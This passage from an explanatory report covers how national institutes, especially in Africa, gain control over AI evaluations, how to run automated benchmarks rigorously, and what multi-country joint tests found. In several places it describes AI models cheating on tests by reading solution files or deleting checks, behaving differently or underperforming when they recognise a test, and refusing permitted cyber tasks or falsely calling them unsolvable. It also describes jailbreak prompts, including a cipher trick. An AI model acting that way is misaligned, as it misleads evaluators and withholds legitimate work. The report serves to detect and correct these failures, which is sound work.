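Adan and colleagues ask what an evaluator would need to meet such conditions on its own terms and keep meeting them. Their framework, PAAI, has four dimensions. Power concerns who controls the evaluation. Access covers the terms on which the evaluator can use computing power and models, including how long the arrangement lasts and whether it can be renewed. Adequacy concerns whether the evaluation is rigorous and fits the place it is meant to inform. Independence concerns whether the evaluator can choose what to test, publish the results, and repeat or continue the work without anyone else's approval.

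Power over an evaluation can be divided into two parts. Design authority is control over what the evaluation tests and how it scores the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the evaluation runs on. For example, a Ghanaian team might write 200 questions about mobile-money fraud for a foreign laboratory. The team would have some design authority because it chose the content, but the laboratory would set the scoring rules and run the questions on its own account. When a new model came out, the team couldn't repeat the test unless the laboratory agreed.

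#### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project separately, then settled their differences by discussion.

| Project | What it did | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of African participants |
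|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's multilingual exercise | Kenya annotated answers in Kiswahili | External | External | None |
| Network's agent exercise | Kenya wrote fraud and phishing tasks | Partial | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google Research | Tested medical models on African herbal remedies | External | External | Not assessed |
| University of Barcelona | Tested an ultrasound model on scans from five African countries | External | External | Not assessed |
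| Uhura | Translated two English benchmarks into six languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| AfroBench | Tested models in 64 languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Translated three tasks into 17 languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| Qhala | Criticised OpenAI's medical benchmark | African-led | None used | Of the critique only |
| Rwandan review | Reviewed studies of AI in African universities | African-led | None used | Of the analysis only |
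| Lelapa AI | Built and tested a small language model | African-led | Partial | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Trained and tested speech recognition in two languages | African-led | African-led | High |
| SAfriSenti | Analysed sentiment in tweets in five languages | African-led | African-led | High |

Adan and colleagues call the first four projects extractive collaboration, the next five dependent innovation and the last three constrained independence. Control over design was never enough on its own to raise a project's independence above partial. For example, an African research community designed Uhura and published freely, but the project tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI, where several co-authors worked. The testing would have stopped if OpenAI had ended the credits. IrokoBench drew support from five short-term sources, each with its own application.

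Hardware shortages explain less than one might expect. The Barcelona study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, yet the African hospitals only collected the scans. Sunbird's study used about 20 GPU-hours, which would cost $50 at $2.50 an hour. The two projects with high independence were small. A foundation grant funded one, and the other used university computers and paid cloud services.

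The evidence is weaker than the table may make it appear. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly create the link between independence and infrastructure, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for statistical analysis. Their coding rule treats credits from a company as partial infrastructure authority, yet Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench all used such credits and are coded as external. Lelapa AI, which also used credits, is coded as partial, perhaps because it was testing its own model. If the three benchmarks were recoded as partial, no project that ran models would have African-led design with wholly external infrastructure, and the main finding would lose most of its support.

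Sunbird and SAfriSenti were also independent because they used models they had trained or adapted themselves. In none of the twelve projects did an African team test a closed frontier model under conditions it set itself, which is what a national institute would want to do. The projects show that a small team can control every part of an evaluation if it chooses a model to which nobody can withdraw access.

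#### Twenty-nine roles in joint tests

To check whether these patterns only reflect African poverty, Adan and colleagues coded the role of each member institute in the Network's three published joint exercises (November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025). With ten members, this gave 29 records rather than 30, because the US did not take part in the third exercise.

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Singapore and the UK led and ran models in all three exercises, and the US and Japan did so in one each. Australia ran models in two exercises without leading any, while France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran them in one each. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs. Canada's role in the multilingual exercise was close to Kenya's, as it translated and annotated Cantonese and Farsi and wrote the analyses. Because Canada is a rich country, a lack of money can't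 fully explain why some participants have no documented runs.

Kenya's role grew between the exercises. In the multilingual exercise, its staff annotated answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the agent exercise, they also built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools an agent would need to attempt them. Apart from the leads, only France also contributed new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions, so the Kenyan staff had little say over the scoring. They were the people best able to spot errors in Kiswahili, which was one of the three languages, with Telugu and Hindi, in which automated judges were least reliable.

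The absence of a documented run is weak evidence that an institute could not do one. Japan has no recorded runs in the third exercise, although it had run models in the second. France contributed a cyber benchmark to the second exercise without running models, then ran its own tests in the third. Members may have divided the work by agreement. Adan and colleagues relied on published documents, which may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than that of others, and they say these documents cannot establish whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles. They could not code the seven non-lead members in the pilot because the report did not name them. They plan to conduct interviews, which would resolve much of this uncertainty.

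Their coding also leaves out pressure from an institute's own government. The US led an exercise and ran its own models, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the US centre now report informally to a White House office.

### Ways to fill the gaps

Dias drew on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa to recommend five strategies for developing countries. They should base their choice of what to assess on a national risk assessment, choose suitable methods, build skills and infrastructure, set criteria, and cooperate with both richer countries and each other.

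The remedies below differ in how much they cost an institute and in who can later withdraw them. The dollar figures are illustrative. For example, the regional institute's cost of $2 million a year, shared among ten countries, is based on 20 staff at $80,000 each, one rented GPU server and $225,000 for tests.

| Remedy | Cost to the national institute | Who keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| Provider credits | Almost no cash, but repeated applications | The company, which can decline to renew |
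| Multi-year grant | Almost no cash, but reports to the funder | The institute, until the grant ends |
| Secondment | The salary of each person who is away | The host during the stay; the institute keeps the skills if the person returns |
| Shared computing power | A share of the running costs | Whoever allocates the machine time |
| Open-weight models | About $4,000 for 200 hours on eight GPUs | The institute |
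| Regional institute for Africa | About $200,000 a year | The member governments, if funders attach no conditions |

Credits are the quickest form of help, but also the most awkward for an institute that expects to publish unfavourable findings. Adan and colleagues reviewed the programmes that the African projects had used and found none that renews automatically. None of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts credits from six firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Having several donors protects an evaluator's general computing budget, but it doesn't help much if one company objects to a finding, because only that company can provide early access to its own models.

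A grant of three to five years lets an institute hire staff before it knows which model they will test. All twelve African projects ran on time-limited resources, and project money seldom pays for rerunning a test after the project ends. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy alone is too unpredictable to fix this, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common assessment fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the first money. Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, has suggested letting the companies under audit pay into such funds but not select the auditor. The fund's board would also have to be independent of the companies, which could otherwise choose the evaluators indirectly.

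Secondments address the shortage of skills, which money for computers doesn't fix. An engineer who spends six months at the UK or Singapore institute can learn how to set up a run, read transcripts and recognise a broken test. The danger is that the host or a nearby company offers the engineer a permanent job. Sending two people helps, as does agreeing in advance on a test they will rerun at home. Any access they had to unreleased models will probably end when they leave.

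Several countries could rent or build a GPU cluster together, which makes sense if each needs it for only a few weeks a year. They should agree beforehand who goes first when an important model comes out, because everyone will want the machines in the same week. Shared GPUs don't help with closed models, so for those the countries would do better to share a budget for requests.

Open-weight models are the best place for most institutes to start. Staff can practise working at every level of access described above, including fine-tuning and studying the model's internals, and nobody can withdraw the model after an unflattering report. The institute can also repeat a test years later on the same weights. However, it will learn less about stronger closed models and nothing about the safeguards around a company's hosted service. To test those, it still needs the public interface and, where possible,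 an access agreement with the company.

The most ambitious remedy is a regional institute, which Segun and colleagues proposed for Africa. Adan and colleagues similarly argue for permanent evaluation infrastructure there, with multi-year funding, dedicated computing power and authority over priorities. None of their twelve projects is documented as having all three of a permanent team, a multi-year mandate and dedicated computing power. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate, so adding computing power there might be cheaper than starting from nothing. Other governments may reasonably object to a regional body that answers to Kenya's government, and they would have to agree on which of Africa's 1,500 to 3,000 languages to test first. Although developers would find it harder to refuse ten governments than one, none would be obliged to give the institute early access to its models.

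Changing how the Network runs its joint exercises would cost much less. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant lead at least one category of harm, including its metrics and scoring, and receive model access and computing power directly. Participants could also publish separately and keep the tools and data they helped to build. Adan and colleagues judge that Kenya's part in the agent exercise partly met the conditions on design and independence but did not meet the one on infrastructure. Running ten tasks through an interface would probably have cost much less than writing them. In the next exercise, the coordinator could give Kenya an account and a budget for requests, and let its staff run the tasks themselves.

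## Running an automated evaluation step by step

An automated evaluation gives a model a fixed list of questions, and a program or a judge model scores the answers. It suits a new institute because a few people can run it and repeat it whenever a new model comes out. Two public documents explain how to run one: the US centre's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, published in January 2026, and the Network's best-practice document, published that July.

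NIST divides the work into three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's document covers the first two in much the same order but leaves out the interpretation of results, so evaluators need NIST's draft for that. The public had until 31 March to comment on the draft, and NIST's announcements up to early December don't include a final version.

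NAAIMES limits its advice to existing tests with automatic scoring, mostly of capability. It doesn't cover building a new test, evaluating an agent, attacking a model's safeguards (red-teaming), measuring propensity or running an uplift study. For uplift, the newest guidance is the US draft announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. The omissions are large because an evaluator who follows only the Network's document learns how well a model answers questions, while governments also worry about what it does when it acts by itself for hours. Much of the procedure still applies to agents, and several of the failures described below come from agent tests.

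### From an objective to a benchmark

In a hypothetical example, a biosecurity agency asks an institute whether a new open-weight model gives much better help with laboratory work on viruses than the model it replaces. They agree that the agency will pay for a longer study with specialists if the new model shows a gain of 10 percentage points.

After setting the objective, the institute defines the measurement construct, which is the specific ability the test should measure. "Finding the mistake in a written laboratory procedure" is a better construct than the vague "knowledge of virology" because it makes clear that the result won't cover manual skill or the ability to read a photograph of a cell culture. If a test mixes several abilities, NAAIMES recommends measuring each one separately. Otherwise, a model that reads images badly might get a low total, and the agency would conclude that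 it knows little about viruses.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. Suppose the institute finds a public benchmark of 400 multiple-choice questions, each with a procedure and four possible mistakes to choose from. A model might do well by ruling out implausible options without understanding the procedure. The institute can check this quickly by deleting the procedures and asking the questions again. A model guessing at random should get about 25%, so a score of 60% would mean that the model can work out many of the answers from the options alone.

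External validity is whether a result holds outside the test. NIST lists as an open question how well tests before release predict a model's risks and impacts afterwards. The institute could therefore report that the new model finds more mistakes in written procedures, but not how many more people could grow a virus with its help. NAAIMES warns that automatic scoring can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score. Real users don't give a model four options to choose from, so the institute should decide deliberately whether multiple choice is close enough to real use to answer its question.

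The benchmark also has to be hard enough to show improvement. If the old model already scores 94%, the test is close to saturated and the new model cannot gain 10 points. A human baseline helps to interpret scores, because 55% is slightly above specialist level if specialists get 50% but far below it if they get 95%.

Some benchmarks have errors in their answer keys. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives an example from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Agents that confidently solved a task were marked wrong, so they looked overconfident. When the researchers used only questions they had verified, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own success. An institute should work through a sample of questions by hand before it commits to a benchmark, because known faults may not be listed in one place. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues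 (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that reports of such faults are scattered across blog posts, papers and social media, and propose a public list for each benchmark.

Contamination means that the questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. In the invented case, it could produce a false alarm, because the newer model's training data is more likely to include a public benchmark, and the model might gain 10 points from memory alone. One precaution is a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators put in their files. Model developers can use it to filter those files out of their training data, and a model that can complete the string was probably trained on them. This only works if developers cooperate and nobody copies the questions without the string.

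ISED recommends keeping some questions private and comparing a model's scores on the public and private questions. If a model gets 90% of 300 public questions right and 78% of 100 private ones, the 12-point gap has a margin of about 9 points either way, so it is probably not chance. Evaluators have to pick the private questions at random, because otherwise those questions may be harder than the public ones. ISED argues for withholding a large proportion, because a developer can use the released questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training.

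The US standards agency, NIST, now runs a programme on this principle. Its AI Technology Evaluation grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The programme will initially focus on models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, so it won't replace a country's own private questions on viruses or fraud.

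### Designing the protocol

The protocol is the full set of evaluation procedures, covering which questions to ask, how to word them, which settings to use and how to score the answers. NAAIMES considers it best practice to preregister, which means agreeing on the experiments, and even reviewing a draft of the report, before the team starts work on the model. This makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards because its results are flattering or alarming.

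An institute comparing two models should always score them by the same rules, but whether it should give them the same prompt depends on the question. If it wants to know which model works better in an existing product, it should keep the product's prompt. Measuring the best each model can do may require a different prompt for each, because wording that suits one model can confuse another.

Several settings can change the score. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and answers can vary between runs even when it is set to zero. Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before answering, and more effort usually improves the score and raises the cost. Evaluators should record both, along with the company that hosted the model and whether its safeguards were on.

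They also have to decide how many attempts the model gets and how to combine them. A common measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of solving the task is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which is the relevant number for an attacker who needs only one success. A hospital needs the model to be right every time, and a model that is right 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of being right five times in a row.

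### Eliciting capability without fooling oneself

Capability elicitation can change a result as much as the choice of model. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into steps, give it tools such as a command line, or have it write several answers and choose the best. They can also put it inside a scaffold, a program that guides it through repeated attempts, or have copies of the model criticise each other. Research suggests these techniques can improve performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power. Two institutes that use different techniques could therefore report very different scores for the same model on the same questions.

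The UK institute starts with a baseline and a pilot study, and its researchers share failed experiments as well as successful ones so colleagues don't repeat them. It also considers who might use the model. A criminal with little technical skill can copy a good prompt from a forum but probably can't build a team of cooperating agents, so a test of what that person could do should use simpler elicitation than a test of what a state could.

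All this tuning can lead a tester to mistake luck for ability. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 80 questions, every prompt has a true success rate of 80%, and the errors fall on different questions each time. The best of the 20 will score about 88% by chance alone, and reporting that score would make the model look about 8 points better than it is.

NAAIMES recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets to prevent this. For the invented benchmark of 400 questions, the division could look like this:

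| Set | Recommended size | Questions | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 questions | 4 | Reading answers by hand and spotting obvious problems |
| Tuning | 70–80% | 316 | Comparing prompts and settings |
| Held-out | 20–30% | 80 | The final run, which gives the reported score |

Holding questions back makes the result less precise. For a score p on n questions, the 95% margin is approximately

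margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 80 questions and a score of 80%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 80), or about 9 points either way. Using all 400 questions would reduce the margin to about 4 points, but the tester could no longer rule out that tuning had inflated the score.

NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters. The institute could tune on 100 questions, keep 296 for the final run and cut its margin of error to less than 5 points. Two good prompts would be harder to tell apart with only 100 questions, but the institute mainly needs to find large improvements, such as a wording that stops the model from refusing. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a held-out set of 25 would have a margin of about 16 points, so the institute would do better to tune on a similar benchmark, or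 borrow another institute's settings, and use all 100 questions for the result.

### Tools, trial runs and logs

An institute doesn't have to write the software for all this itself. The UK institute's Inspect, open source since spring 2024, and Singapore's Moonshot both come with many public benchmarks installed. They send the questions to the model, handle errors such as a dropped connection, and log the results. According to UK AISI, Inspect also supports prompt engineering, tool use, multi-turn conversations and scoring by a judge model. A companion library, Inspect Scout, searches and analyses the logs. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* describes the playbook as a guide to the methods the institute has developed around these tools.

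An institute that uses a common framework introduces fewer errors of its own, and other institutes can repeat its tests more easily. Its staff still have to write some code, for example to load a local benchmark. NAAIMES advises them to keep components such as the questions, the model connection and the scoring separate, so that they can replace one without changing the others. It also advises them to number each version of the evaluation, because otherwise scores from March and June may come from different tests with the same name.

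The first run should be small. The team might send ten tuning questions to the model, check that the answers arrive complete and that the scoring works, fix any problems and try again with 50. A mistake in the scoring code costs a few dollars to find this way but could waste the whole budget in a full run. The team runs the held-out set only after both trials work as expected.

The logs should contain every model input and output. If a judge model scores the answers, the team also logs the judge's work. Each log should include the exact model version, the hosting company, all the settings and the commit hash, which identifies the software version. It should also have a label showing whether it comes from a debugging, tuning or final run. Without these details, someone looking into an odd result a year later probably won't be able to find out whether it came from the model or the test.

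### Reading transcripts

A transcript is the record of one attempt, including any reasoning the tester can see and any commands the model gave. The best guide to reading transcripts is *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by the UK and US institutes and several outside groups. It works through a case in which a model kept refusing and the score alone did not show it.

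The researchers gave agents Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, and ran it ten times, for 400 attempts. The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the failed attempts, they found that agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because the models phrased them in different ways.

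The researchers built a scanner, a language model with written instructions for sorting transcripts into four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal in which the agent avoids the task without saying so, and a refusal that lasts to the end. They tried it first on 10 transcripts, then on 20. Sometimes the scanner began solving the puzzle in the transcript instead of classifying the transcript, so they rewrote its instructions. They then compared its labels with a researcher's and found 99% agreement. During this check they noticed that some models gave up and claimed that the puzzle was unsolvable or the computer faulty, so they added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal.

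The 99% figure may not hold elsewhere. One researcher supplied the labels, and the team tested the revised scanner on the same labelled transcripts that had prompted the revision. The account is also inconsistent about which model did the scanning and how many transcripts the team checked. An institute should therefore label some of its own transcripts, including some that the scanner did not flag, and set some aside until the scanner is finished. Dubois and colleagues recommend having the scanner explain its reasoning before giving a label and cite the relevant lines, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

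Refusals can greatly change a result. If a model solves 120 of 400 tasks and refuses 100, its score is 30%, but it solved 40% of the tasks it attempted. Even 40% may not reflect its real ability, since it may have refused the hardest tasks. The evaluator should rerun the refused tasks with different prompts or, if the developer agrees, with a version of the model that has its safeguards off. NAAIMES acknowledges that there is no robust method for avoiding unintended refusals, so the evaluator should also report how many remained.

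Nobody can read every transcript of a large evaluation, but even a modest random sample is useful. If a fault affects 5% of transcripts, reading 60 gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading transcripts where problems are likely, such as runs that hit a limit, tasks with very different results on repeated attempts, and successes that took suspiciously few steps.

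### Four other common failures

NIST defines **cheating** as a model exploiting a loophole in the test to score higher without being better at the skill the test is supposed to measure. The model might look up the answers online, find a solution file left on the test machine, or delete the checks that its code fails. Signs of cheating include very quick success and solving hard tasks while failing easy ones. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* starts with reviewing transcripts, and a scanner does this better if its instructions include the intended solution. The evaluator then closes the loophole, for example by cutting off internet access that the task doesn't need, and reruns the affected tasks for every model in the comparison.

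**Awareness of being tested.** A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or perform below its ability. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, researchers discovered only later that error messages had shown the models a file path containing the word "benchmark". Evaluators can search transcripts for words like "test" and "scenario", including in the model's reasoning, which may be the only place a model mentions its suspicion. They should remove the cues they find, rerun a sample and report how often the model mentioned being tested. NAAIMES warns that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it, and measuring this is still a research problem.

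**Degraded serving.** The company or institute that runs a model may store its parameters at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), limit how much text the model can take in, or format the prompts wrongly. The model still answers fluently, so the only visible sign may be a score below the developer's published one. NAAIMES suggests checking the exploratory questions against published scores, but two to five questions can reveal only a serious breakdown. With five questions, a model whose accuracy has fallen from 80% to 60% still has a 34% chance of getting at least four right. The tuning set is large enough to show such a fall. If the score is well below the published one, the team can try another host or ask the developer for the recommended settings before going on.

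**A biased judge model.** Judge models can give longer answers higher scores, and some favour their own answers or those of similar models. These biases are especially likely to distort comparisons because they can raise one model's scores more than another's, whereas a judge that overscores both equally may still rank them correctly. Human graders should therefore check a random sample of each model's answers without seeing the judge's scores, so that the evaluator can compare the judge's errors for each model. Each language needs a separate check. Using a judge from a different developer also helps.

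The human grades can also correct the judge's score, a technique called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the corrected score is

corrected score = judge's score on all the answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the sample

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 1,000 answers. On a separate sample of 100, it also passes 80, while human graders pass 72. The humans reject ten answers that the judge passed and accept two that it failed. The corrected score is 72%, with a margin of about 7 points. The judge's score alone would have a margin of only 2.5 points, but centered on 80%, which is too high. The 100 human grades alone would have a margin of about 9 points. The correction still depends heavily on the human graders, so an evaluator who needs a more precise result should pay for more of their time before paying for more judge scores.

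### How much a score can show

The simple margin formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. If a model answers 100 of 100 questions correctly, it gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a score p on n questions, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

A perfect score on 100 questions gives an interval of 96% to 100%. For a score of 83, the formula gives a centre of 81.8% and a half-width of 7.3 points, which matches the Canadian institute's interval of 74% to 89%. The rival's score of 87 has an interval of 79% to 92%.

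The two intervals overlap, but overlap by itself doesn't prove that a difference is chance. Scores of 83 and 93 out of 100 also have overlapping Wilson intervals, yet the difference between them is probably real. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For scores of 83 and 87, the difference is 4 points, plus or minus about 10, so the second model could be anywhere from about 6 points worse to about 14 points better than the first.

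Before running a test, an evaluator can calculate how many questions it needs. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists, and 80% is a common target. If each model gets its own independent sample of questions, the number per model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. With true success rates of 83% and 87%, the result is 7.85 × 0.2542 / 0.0016, or about 1,250 questions for each model. Many benchmarks don't have that many.

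Giving both models the same questions can reduce the number. Some questions are hard for every model and some are easy for every model, and neither kind says much about which model is better. The useful ones are those that only one model gets right. If b is the share that only the first model gets right and c the share that only the second does, the difference between the models is d = c − b and the number of questions is

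n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − d²) / d²

Suppose that on 4% of the questions only the first model is right, and on 8% only the second is. The difference is still 4 points, but about 580 questions are enough. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, b and c would be about 11% and 15%, and the formula would give 1,250 again. Models often get the same questions wrong, so pairing usually reduces the number of questions needed, but the evaluator won't know by how much until a trial run gives estimates of b and c.

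The institute in the invented case is looking for a larger gap of 10 percentage points. If the trial suggests that 5% of the questions will be ones only the old model gets right and 15% ones only the new model gets right, the institute needs about 150 questions. The standard split holds out only 80, which is too few, but the alternative holds out 296, which is more than enough.

Running the same questions several times helps less than it seems to. Princeton University researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models and found that an agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions. Repeated runs average out this randomness, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having chosen one set of questions and not another. If B is the variance in difficulty between questions, W the average variance between runs on the same question, and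 k the number of runs, the margin is

margin = 1.96 × √((B + W/k) / n)

Suppose two models both score 80% on 80 questions. The first always gets the same 64 right, so B is 0.16 and W is zero, and after five runs its margin is still 9 points. The second has an 80% chance on every question, so B is zero and W is 0.16, and five runs cut its margin to 4 points. An evaluator who treats five runs of 80 questions as 400 separate questions would report 4 points for both, which is too small for the first. The difference also matters to a buyer, who can keep the first model away from tasks it always fails but can't predict when the second will fail.

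In AI 800-3, a later statistics report, NIST separates a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from its generalised accuracy on the wider set of similar questions they represent. The formulas above estimate generalised accuracy. NIST proposes estimating it with generalised linear mixed models, which can account for both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. It tested the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely. As ExecutiveGov noted, this advantage depends on specifying the statistical model correctly, so the method requires someone with statistical training. A small institute without a statistician can use the simpler formulas and save the result for each question and run, so that a better-staffed partner can do the fuller analysis later.

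## Testing the same models in several countries

When institutes in different countries run the same test on the same model and get different scores, the difference must come from chance or from how they ran the test. A joint test therefore shows how far a government can rely on a score from abroad. The Network has published three joint exercises. Better models have since replaced the 2024 and 2025 models it tested, so the scores are a poor guide to anything a government might buy today. But the participants were more interested in the methods than the scores, and both the methods and the mistakes are still useful.

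| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Do three institutes get the same score? | Do safeguards hold outside English? | How should institutes test agents? |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for cyber (names withheld) |
| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language, plus 119 security puzzles |
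| Languages | 14 on one benchmark | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks only |
| Runs behind the main results | Not stated | One | One for fraud and data leaks, ten for cyber |

### One model, three scores

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B over two months in late 2024, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). One of the benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the US team's test, 94.8% in the UK team's and 89.9% in the Singapore team's.

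The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had set different limits on how much the model could write, and their programs extracted the final answer from the text differently. A model gets no marks if it reaches the limit before giving its answer, or if it writes "18 dollars" when the program accepts only "18".

After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The model's apparent error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so most of the original errors came from the set-up. The UK score was still 1.6 points below the US score, which is more than either team's stated margin, so the debugging probably didn't remove every difference.

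On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which the text doesn't answer some of the questions, the scores differed although nobody had made a mistake. The measure was F1, which combines precision P (here, the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer) and recall R (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The UK team gave basic instructions with no examples and got a score of 73.3. The Singapore team added four examples and got 77.5. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning, wrote stricter instructions, spent longer improving them and got 82.7. The teams' remedy for this variation was to document their choices and report the range of scores across prompts.

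Only the US team ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. The members concluded that they needed native speakers and made languages the subject of the next exercise.

### Safeguards in ten languages

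The second exercise tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set of prompts had 251 attempts to break the model's safeguards (jailbreaks), 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless, which helps detect models that refuse too much. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm.

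Singapore ran the models in every language, while Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different set-ups. Most of the other work was linguistic. Each institute checked the answers in one to three languages, and Australia brought in researchers from CSIRO's Data61, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Nine members took part. The US is not listed among them, although Adan and colleagues counted it as a participant.

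Vij and colleagues report more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. That matches nine full sets, but Canada used only 148 prompts in Cantonese and 248 in Farsi, which would bring the total closer to 5,300.

On average across the languages, humans judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards in the other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, but within about 10–15% for both models. They were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably. On privacy, English scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. A language that came close to English on average could still have a serious gap in one category.

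Some prompts no longer tested what they were meant to when used in another country. One Cantonese prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poetry. The Canadian annotators applied Canadian law, under which that copyright expired at the start of 2016, so helping would have been harmless. Canada also found that machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly produced Mandarin and needed heavy editing. The models also had trouble staying in Cantonese, and one answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English.

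A model can also look safe because it misread the prompt. A French jailbreak told the model to avoid discussing space travel, then hid a question about the first crewed Moon landing in a simple cipher. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country. Its answer passed the test, but a model better at ciphers might have failed.

#### How well the judge model did

A third model also judged every answer. It disagreed with human annotators in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, one user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The tested model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but explained what the sample would need. The judge model accepted this answer because of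 the warning, but the human annotator did not.

The judge also missed refusals that didn't come at the beginning of a response. In Farsi, the models often explained themselves before refusing, perhaps because a blunt refusal is considered rude. The judge gave different verdicts on the Farsi and English versions of a ballad about a gunslinger who defends a town with illegal ammunition. It rejected the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name, for implicitly endorsing illegal weapons, but did not object to the English one, whose hero was called Caleb.

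A judge's reliability can depend on the question. In French, the judge disagreed with humans about whether an answer was acceptable in only 3% of cases, but on two of the datasets it disagreed with them 8% of the time about whether the answer was a refusal. Disagreement rates can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. Humans accepted about 79% of the answers across the two models, so a judge that approved every answer would have disagreed with them about 21% of the time, only slightly more than this judge's 18.9%.

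The human labels also had weaknesses. Most languages had few annotators, Farsi had only one, and the annotation rules were sometimes odd. For example, one model gave detailed help with making fake videos of a public figure to spread false news, and the rules counted the answer as acceptable because it included a warning. The Cantonese annotator recorded a doubt about this. The main results came from a single run, although checks in a few languages suggested that repeated runs would give similar results.

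### Agents that leak data or help with fraud

The third exercise moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe two strands in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on cybersecurity. The first used 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in each of nine languages. That makes about 1,400 tasks and 1,200 tools, although UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* rounds the number of tasks up to 1,500. The languages now included Hindi, but no longer Cantonese or Malay.

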